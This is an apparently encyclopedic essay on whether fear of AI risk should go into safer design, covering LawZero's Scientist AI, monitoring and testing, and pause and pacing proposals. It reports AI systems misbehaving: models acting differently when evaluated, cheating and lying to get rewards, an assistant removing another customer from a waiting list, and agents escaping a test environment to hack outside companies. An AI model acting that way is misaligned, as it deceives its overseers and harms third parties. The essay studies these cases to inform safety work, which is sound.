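# Whether fear of AI risk should go into safer design, and whether long-range worry distracts from present harms

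## What the dispute is about

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will make biased decisions about loans or prison sentences, and some fear that it will end the human species. Since about 2014, two claims about such fear have recurred in public debate. The first is that society should respond to it with safer design, meaning changes in how engineers build and test AI systems, rather than with warnings or with rules on use alone. The second is that fear of a distant catastrophe takes attention and money away from the harm that AI systems already do.

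John Browne, an engineer and former chief executive of BP, stated the design claim plainly in Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI*. He wanted "constructive action and regulation, rather than hand-wringing and alarmism", and computers that people can control. Others would use the alarm to raise money for safer design. Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early and much-cited statement of the distraction claim in the Nature article *There is a blind spot in AI research*, arguing that fears about future AI "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems".

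The design claim is a recommendation, and whether it is good advice depends on whether fear moves money and engineers towards safety work and whether that work makes systems safer. The distraction claim is a factual claim that attention to long-range risk reduces what people do about present harms. People who make it usually also recommend talking less about extinction, which requires a value judgement as well. Someone could accept that warnings of extinction lead to somewhat less work on biased software and still think the warnings are justified.

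Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separated researchers' disagreements about values from their disagreements about facts. The questions about values include whether we owe more to people alive today than to those who will live later, and whether the worst-off should come first. The factual questions include how fast AI will advance, how severe a given harm will be, and whether anyone can usefully work on a problem so early. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. He doubted whether work done now could help, which is a question of fact.

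A person can also accept either claim without the other. Crawford and Calo valued methods that build users' wishes into a technology, but objected that designers who use them tend to assume the system will be built, so the methods give little help in deciding whether to build it. They held the distraction claim but doubted that design was enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose work Browne praised, treats long-range risk as a design problem. He wants to build systems that are uncertain about their own objectives, because such a system would let people switch it off. Someone can support that work and also think that concern about the far future helps the case against present harms. A person who holds both claims might want the fear to go into testing the systems now in use. Someone who wanted development to stop, and thought that saying so did not distract from present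 harms, would reject both.

### Present harm, long-range risk and existential risk

Present harm is damage that AI systems already do. Crawford and Calo cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as future reoffenders.

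Long-range risk is harm that people expect from future, more capable AI systems. Such a system might guide a small group through making a new pathogen that kills a great many people. Existential risk is the kind of long-range risk that involves human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Kasirzadeh (2024) retells in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In it, engineers tell a machine far more intelligent than people to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine kills everyone, without malice, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

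*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both critics and proponents move between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. The paper restricts "existential" to extinction, since popular debate is mostly about that. This definition leaves out a civilisation that survives in permanent ruin.

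In practice, "present" and "long-range" distinguish harms by severity and certainty as well as by time. People tend to picture present harms as limited and well documented, and long-range risks as enormous and speculative. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who examined the similar pair "near-term" and "long-term", separate the date at which a technology exists from the date at which its effects arrive, because the two can differ. For example, an algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality for generations. That effect could be severe, and nobody could be certain of it in advance.

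Such mixtures lead people to rebut claims their opponents haven't made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Bostrom thought it was worth preparing for because of how large its effects could be.

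Severity and certainty also conflict as reasons to prioritise a risk, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict does much to divide the field. Those who put severity first can appeal to a rule that the philosopher Price (2024) defends in *Big bang, low bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. As a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights. One chance in 10 million of killing all eight billion people gives an expected loss of 800 lives, not counting anyone not yet born. The probability is the weak point of this calculation, because for advanced AI it has to come from contested expert judgement. Critics who put certainty first need no such estimate, because they can point to people whom faulty systems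 have already harmed.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The distinction between present harm and existential risk is not always clear. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden event in which one superintelligent system overwhelms humanity. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions add up over years and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this process to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major effect.

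Her illustration is set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each reader has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break in through household devices. Then attackers use AI to strike power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust what they read, so governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of these harms would have ended civilisation alone, and milder forms of most of them exist today.

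If Kasirzadeh is right, people who repair present harms are also reducing existential risk, and anything that drew them away from that work would increase it. The strength of this argument is uncertain, because her scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and she leaves the computer simulations that might support it to later research. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity ending by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel everywhere quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery could become impossible.

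The accumulative hypothesis also does not remove the need to choose. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls against a decisive catastrophe, like those governments use to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and many separate bodies to guard against an accumulative one, each watching its own sector and sharing what it finds. She wants both, but a government with few qualified staff would have to divide them between the two.

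### What attention to long-range risk might divert

The word "distraction" leaves open what the present harms are supposed to lose. There are at least five candidates, and they behave differently.

Public attention is easy to imagine as a fixed quantity, since a front page has only so much room. Researchers often call the weight people give an issue compared with other issues its salience, which is distinct from their opinion about it. Worry need not be limited in the same way, because a person who becomes more afraid of extinction need not become less afraid of losing a job, and may become more so. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) measured this kind of worry when they tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their experiments bear on what members of the public think, and only indirectly on what institutions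 do.

Any one donor or research council has limited money, but the total can grow if alarm brings in new donors. Each scientist's time is also limited, but a frightening problem may attract scientists who would otherwise have worked on neither long-range risks nor present harms. Crawford and Calo were mainly concerned with these two resources. They complained about what researchers were attending to, and they asked governments, foundations and companies to invest more in studying how AI systems affect society.

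Lawmakers' time is perhaps the scarcest of the five. A legislature can debate only a few bills on a subject in a session, so agenda-setting, the process of choosing which problems it takes up, matters a great deal. Yet one bill can deal with several problems, so a hearing on long-range risk may also produce a rule about fraud.

Economists call it crowding out when one cause loses because another has gained attention, money or time. Two concerns are complements when more of one brings more of the other. Either relation is possible for each of the five resources, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others. Voters' worry could hold steady, for instance, while a large foundation changed its grants. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, even though attention is not always a fixed sum. For example, removing biased material from a system's training data might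 be urgent on one view of the risks and useless on another. Price agrees that limited time and money force choices, and concludes that one community should study both kinds of risk together.

### How the dispute developed

Many elements of the dispute were in place by early 2015. During 2014, the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "more dangerous than nukes" and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that it could end the human race. Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* later quoted their words with some scorn. The following January, Prescott (2015) looked back in *No Need to Panic* on a year of such warnings from leading figures in science and industry. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for safer AI design with built-in safety measures. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone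 Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* criticised CNET and BBC News for turning a calm document into a frightening story.

In 2016 an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its mocking "Luddite award" to a group of "alarmists" that included Musk and Hawking. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that *Nature* responded with an editorial defending their concerns as legitimate.

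Crawford and Calo's article appeared in the same journal that October. They had helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, and were struck that hospitals and courts were using AI systems without an agreed method for assessing the lasting effects. One of their examples shows how such a system can go wrong unnoticed. Researchers had trained a program on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications, and it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home. The hospital had always sent those patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as having needed further treatment. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers from many disciplines to examine a system's social setting at every stage, from conception to regulation. They gave good evidence that deployed systems do harm, but offered no count of papers, grants or staff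 to support their further claim that fear of the future had distracted researchers.

By 2018 the researcher Seth Baum was describing two factions, "presentists" and "futurists". The dispute reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development, and soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods, began warning publicly about the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded on 15 May that experts had been describing the present risks for years and that these were "real and here now".

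On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement whose signatories asked the world to give reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The Center said in the same release, but not in the statement, that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. A short preamble to the statement mentioned a broad range of urgent risks and said that people found the most severe ones hard to raise (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

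Critics replied within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. In June a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, sided with the critics, though the journal had defended Musk and Hawking seven years earlier. In August Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in TIME, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that believing in those risks was no reason to keep quiet about present harms.

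For most of this period, the critics could fairly call loss of control over AI speculative. But in 2026, several developers reported that their own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, had acted outside their instructions. The incidents fell far short of an existential catastrophe, but they included some of what people had considered long-range risks.

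## The case for turning fear into safer design

News that an AI agent has exceeded its instructions can frighten the public, or it can lead an engineer to work out which part of the system to change. People who favour safer design want the engineer's response. They argue that fear alone gives people nothing to do and may turn them against a useful technology.

### Whom to worry about

In a Scientific American essay published in or soon after August 2019, John Browne wrote that talking to leading AI researchers had left him doubtful that anyone would build a machine with general, human-like intelligence soon, if ever. If such a machine is impossible, he wrote, "many concerns about AI evaporate", and engineers can concentrate on making AI controllable. He valued Stuart Russell's work for proposing safeguards as well as pointing out risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had worked at Google,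 told him that it was "not healthy to just preach a kind of dystopia". Browne argued that if people in the early 20th century had heard only warnings of nuclear war, we would have missed the discoveries that came from understanding the atom.

He gives no evidence that warnings would have stopped the physicists. His advice about design is easier to defend, partly because it doesn't depend on his forecast. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned for years that uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity, also wants the effort to go into building safer systems.

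To make design safer, fear also has to focus on people who can act on it. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *AI Anxiety*, argue that much of the alarm is about programs and ignores the people who build, install and maintain them, which they call "sociotechnical blindness". One of their examples is AI researcher Steve Omohundro's imagined chess-playing robot, which kills a person trying to unplug it because nothing in its chess goal counts against murder. Johnson and Verdicchio ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. To stab anyone, the robot would need an arm, sensors to locate the victim's organs and software to control both, and people would have had to supply these or the means of getting them.

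They blame the anxiety on two further mistakes. People hear that a machine is "autonomous" and imagine human free will, when the word may only mean that its programmers can't predict its exact output. Futurists also describe an endpoint while leaving out the many human decisions needed to reach it.

Johnson and Verdicchio still think that AI can go out of control if its makers set inadequate limits, and that switching it off will be more disruptive as society comes to depend on it. They want people to worry about those who fund AI, design it and decide when it has had enough testing. The knife argument is weaker for a general-purpose agent, since a developer who connects an agent to the internet also gives it access to many tools that nobody selected individually. But somebody still decided to connect it, and Johnson and Verdicchio want the public to examine such decisions.

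### What the 2015 letter paid for

The open letter of January 2015 is an early case of alarm about AI leading to paid research. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentioned "potential pitfalls" without describing any, and asked for research to ensure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The total later passed 11,000. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, said he agreed with the leading researchers who thought AI safety was important, and promised $10 million.

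That summer the institute announced the first grants in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It had chosen 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that helped to pay for them, the first round could use no more than $6 million of Musk's money. Open Philanthropy found more good proposals than this would cover, so it added $1,186,000, which brought the round to almost $7.2 million. The remaining $4 million of Musk's gift was for later work, so the whole programme came to about $11.2 million.

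Several of the projects turned a general worry into an engineering problem. Three teams studied how a system could learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Thomas Dietterich, then president of a leading scientific society for AI, proposed algorithms that would detect situations their designers hadn't foreseen, then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Paul Christiano planned to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if the operator had been involved. But the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI strategy and policy, and other grants funded work on economics and on human control of weapons.

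The programme is good evidence that concern about AI can raise money for safety research. Open Philanthropy thought the programme was very unlikely to have funded the extra projects without its grant, although it expected some of them would have found money elsewhere. The funding alone does not show that the research made any system safer. Open Philanthropy said at the time that the biggest risk was that the work might contribute nothing useful to AI safety.

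### Removing the hazard before adding guards

Chemical engineers have a principle for deciding what kind of safety work to do first. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, developed it in the 1970s. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant made an ingredient of nylon from cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Only a small part of the liquid reacted on each pass, so the operators kept a large quantity circulating, hot and under pressure. A temporary pipe failed, and the escaping vapour caught fire and exploded.

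An engineer could respond to such an accident with stronger pipes, gas alarms and stricter procedures. Kletz asked whether a plant needed to contain so much dangerous material in the first place, and answered in the title of a 1978 paper, "What you don't have, can't leak".

Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design. A designer can use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, keep it cooler or more dilute, or simplify the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make a mistake. Alarms and relief valves then deal with whatever hazard is left. They come second because they can fail and need maintenance for as long as the plant runs, whereas a substance that has been removed can't explode even if the staff forget something. The approach can backfire when removing one hazard creates another. For example, a factory that stores less of a toxic chemical may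 need more deliveries by road.

To apply the principle to AI, a designer has to identify what makes a system dangerous and ask whether the system needs it. This is harder than it was with cyclohexane, because nobody can measure the hazard in tonnes and researchers disagree about what it is.

### Scientist AI, a system without goals

Bengio argues that the hazard comes from AI systems that pursue their own goals. A Turing Award-winning computer scientist, he signed both the 2015 letter and the 2023 statement on extinction. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is developing an alternative called Scientist AI. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian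 dollars. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec* reports that Canada promised 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros. Bengio said that day that he wanted his children and grandchildren to have a future.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for Scientist AI. They describe an agent as having three properties to varying degrees: intelligence, "affordances" (the range of actions open to it), and goal-directedness, which means favouring some outcomes in the world over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. They argue that a system needs all three properties to escape human control and do great damage, so removing any one of them should prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its designers leave out the goals and limit its actions to reporting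 probabilities.

On this account, ordinary AI systems can acquire unwanted goals at two stages of training. They first learn to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that human evaluators like, which can teach a system to flatter or deceive. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how Scientist AI would avoid both problems.

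Software first converts the training text into a record of who said what. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The record shows only that the company said this on a particular date, and the system has to judge from all the evidence whether the product is safe. This way, the system can learn from threats and propaganda without learning to produce them.

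A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a set of prior beliefs on all the available evidence. Given those beliefs and that evidence, each question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained Predictor would give that probability regardless of the effects of its answer. The Predictor can also reach an answer through intermediate hypotheses that people can inspect.

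During training, developers never reward the Predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. They train it on a fixed set of data, and they are not even allowed to choose between two versions by checking which did better in use. Bengio and his co-authors call this "consequence invariance". A weather forecaster whose pay depends on umbrella sales has a reason to predict rain, and marking her only against past weather records would remove that reason.

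Separate software, called the scaffold, handles anything that requires action. It receives a goal from a person, proposes a step and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the step is to cause harm. In Lu and Bengio's example, the step is installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair a security flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The scaffold compares these estimates with limits people have set in advance, then installs the patch, sends it to a person for approval or rejects it.

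The 2026 paper also offers a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would push the risk of a serious harm above a set limit even with its guardrail in place. In simplified notation, the result is:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured some Predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply this share. If, purely for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

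Bengio and his co-authors expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many false reassurances that are consistent with one another, and random errors rarely form such a pattern. They expect C to be small because training does not reward that pattern. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the danger as "extremely small" under stated conditions.

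### What LawZero has yet to prove

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect C and R to be small, but no measurements from a trained system. They list what the software that rewrites the training text must achieve, but have not supplied a finished algorithm for it. If that software recorded a company's mistaken claim as a fact, the Predictor would make the same mistake.

The argument also covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a Predictor whose data contained no sign of a hazard would report a low risk without having any hidden goals. The paper sets aside deliberate misuse, questions attackers design to fool the system, and interactions between several Predictors. It concedes that a network might contain knowledge it can't express in words, which would make its reasoning harder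 to check.

A user could also give Scientist AI the goals its designers left out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could build an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carrying out each answer and reporting back the result. This seriously limits the comparison with Kletz's work, because a customer can't refill a chemical plant with cyclohexane. The researchers recommend technical guardrails against such misuse and say that laws and international treaties are also necessary.

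LawZero also hopes to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would then work like a relief valve, because the agent keeps its goals and the guardrail has to catch every dangerous action. The short-term version in the 2025 plan would be an existing advanced model with some extra training, so it could keep the tendencies that the long-term design is meant to avoid. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would make it expensive. TRT World quotes him as saying that he aimed to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. The Canadian and German money suggests that he has persuaded two governments, but the method has not yet been demonstrated at full scale.

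### From a worry to a test

Safer design also requires evidence that a finished system behaves as its designers intended. People often worry that an AI assistant will do things its user never authorised. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an assistant to move him up a gym waiting list and found that it had removed another customer from the list.

"The assistant must be safe" is too vague to test. A developer could instead require fewer than one unauthorised act per 10,000 tasks. Choosing that number means judging how much harm to accept. An assistant that performed a million tasks a day could meet this requirement and still commit nearly 100 unauthorised acts daily.

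Even a long series of test tasks without an unauthorised act may not show that the assistant meets the requirement. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is 0.9999ⁿ. After 10,000 tasks this is still 37%, so an assistant that fell short of the requirement could easily pass. The chance drops to 5% only after 29,956 tasks.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for this calculation. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For a limit of one in 10,000, n has to be about 30,000. The 95% refers to the reliability of the test, meaning that an assistant with a failure rate of one in 10,000 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. If testers see one failure, they need about 47,400 tasks in total to support the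 same conclusion.

The result depends on how testers choose and check the tasks. If they write 300 tasks and reword each 100 times, they have 30,000 results but perhaps only 300 independent ones, which would support a failure rate limit of one in 100. Testers who catch only half of the unauthorised acts need twice as many tasks to support the same limit.

Passing 30,000 test tasks doesn't show that the assistant meets the limit if the tests leave out the conditions that cause failures in real use. Suppose that one real task in 100 involves a website with a security flaw, and that the assistant exploits the flaw one time in 20. Its true failure rate is five in 10,000, which is five times the limit. If none of the test websites has such a flaw, the assistant will pass all 30,000 tasks, and adding more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

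The figure is also unreliable if the assistant behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI models have begun to detect when they are being evaluated and to adjust their behaviour. Such an assistant might regularly overstep outside the laboratory even if it never did so inside. More laboratory tests would only measure its laboratory behaviour more precisely. This can happen without deception, because a system can learn a goal that happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and testing but the wrong behaviour in new circumstances.

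Developers can get some of the missing evidence by watching the assistant at work. Lu and Bengio propose a silent monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. It never queries the agent or writes to storage the agent can reach, because a capable agent might change its behaviour if it detected the monitoring. The drawback is that the evidence comes from real tasks, so a failure may already have hurt someone.

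Scientist AI would address the problem through its design. A Predictor with no goal that depends on passing a test has no reason to behave differently during one. If LawZero can show that its training method works as intended, the design would provide some of the assurance that testing can't. For now, this assurance rests on the unproven assumptions in the 2026 paper.

### Whether "safe" and "innovative" conflict

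LawZero and its government backers promise AI that is both safe and innovative. A sceptic can object that these aims will sometimes conflict. Testing 30,000 tasks delays a release, a strict guardrail blocks some useful actions, and running a second model to check the first costs money. The conflict is sharpest over autonomy, because customers want agents that pursue goals without supervision, and Scientist AI is designed without goals. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. The sceptic can add that the promise leaves open which aim should give way, whereas people who call for a pause in AI development have said they would put safety first.

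Bengio replies that "safety is itself a core capability", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Part of the reasoning is that, in the Scientist AI design, the training conditions that make predictions accurate also make coordinated deception difficult, so more computing power should improve both accuracy and safety. The 2025 paper contrasts this with experiments in which ordinary systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. It also argues that science can benefit from AI without agents, since a system that only estimates probabilities could still suggest hypotheses and help design experiments.

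Others argue that any fast-moving technology needs to be designed for safety. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of its 2015 grants, Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket. He said that acceleration comes first, but steering becomes necessary as the rocket picks up speed. LawZero adds that systems have to be trustworthy enough for people to adopt them.

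This reply is convincing when the user suffers from the system's mistakes. A company that buys an unreliable assistant will want a better one, so the developer has a commercial reason to improve it. The reply is weaker when the user gains and someone else is harmed, as with the gym waiting list, because buyers may prefer an assistant that oversteps. The mathematics also does not settle whether Scientist AI can compete, since according to the 2026 paper, useful predictive performance depends on assumptions separate from those behind the safety result.

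The governments that fund LawZero have aims besides safety. In LawZero's announcement, Canadian ministers spoke of jobs and competitive industries as well as safety, and the German minister spoke of "technological sovereignty". These aims bring in money that fear alone might not, but they could also make the support less dependable if Scientist AI proved safer than its rivals but slower or less useful.

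## The case for restraint, and the case for reassurance

Companies will go on building agents while LawZero tries to show that Scientist AI works. Advocates of restraint conclude that someone has to slow those companies down, because research into safer design, even if funded, may finish too late. Advocates of reassurance object to the alarm itself, because they expect frightened voters and lawmakers to do more damage than AI will by supporting bad laws, giving up the technology's benefits and letting rivals get ahead.

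### Why money for design may not be enough

The argument for restraint has four premises:

1. Companies may soon build AI that is much more capable than people.
2. If such a system escaped human control, the damage could be catastrophic and perhaps irreversible.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe, and no amount of spending guarantees that anyone will find out in time.
4. Governments and companies can slow development, and doing so would bring more good than harm.

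Paul Christiano, whose safety research was part of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme, now defends this position. He later helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, and then headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes, and that developers should probably slow down now. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50%.

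That figure is one expert's judgement. The cheating is better evidence, but it shows only that the fixes are unreliable today, and they may be reliable by the time much more capable systems arrive. An advocate of restraint can answer that nobody knows how long it will take to develop either reliable fixes or those systems.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts part of the argument although his company builds some of the most advanced models. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow down so prevention could keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an attack in July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped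 a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

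### A pause, a ban or a managed pace

Proposals for restraint differ in what they would stop and for how long. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Almost 34,000 people signed, according to Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both also work on safer design. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Other company leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later, which TIME printed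 in full, but it did not call for any restriction.

In October 2025 the same institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. This prohibition would cover less than the 2023 pause, because companies could keep training more powerful models as long as they were not superintelligent. It could also last much longer, since it has conditions for ending but no end date.

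According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), no country had a law specifically about superintelligence a year later. But Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that his country had in effect already banned it. He said Britain lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and its copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models. Such a ban would weaken whenever someone built a large data centre or Parliament relaxed the copyright rules, even if no one had made superintelligence safe.

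The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of that day's list. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not call for a stop or a pause, and in effect left open when to use the tools. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they turned to governments because they believed no company or country could slow down alone.

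In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes a comparison that distinguishes pausing from pacing. Pausing is like stepping on a car's brakes, while pacing is like choosing not to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter, because he wanted developers to slow down now. He proposed three steps:

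- Every leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult.
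- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that safety researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, and he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His case for slowing down therefore depends on what designers would do with the time.

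On 30 November, Amodei developed the idea into an outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It also proposed two direct limits on speed, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not to develop the next generation. Regulators could also block the training or release of a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the levels.

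Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Unlike the 2025 statement, the bill as described there has no condition under which superintelligence would become legal.

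### Which premises the opponents of restraint deny

Some opponents reject the argument's underlying picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. They object to both hopeful and fearful visions of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

Amodei accepts the danger but denies that stopping is feasible or desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei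 would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry about rivals, leaving only the lost benefits and the belief that safe AI is possible as reasons to continue.

The United States might also lose less ground by pausing alone than Amodei fears. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because the American models Chinese companies can access would be less capable. This applies while China is following the United States, and the effect would shrink if Chinese developers stopped depending on American work.

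### Fear as the hazard

Advocates of reassurance argue that frightened people press lawmakers to act before anyone understands the problem, and that the resulting laws obstruct useful AI as well as dangerous AI. They add that these laws restrict only the people who obey them, which gives criminals and foreign rivals an advantage. They also argue that the feared catastrophe is too unlikely, or too easy to prevent by ordinary means, to justify this harm.

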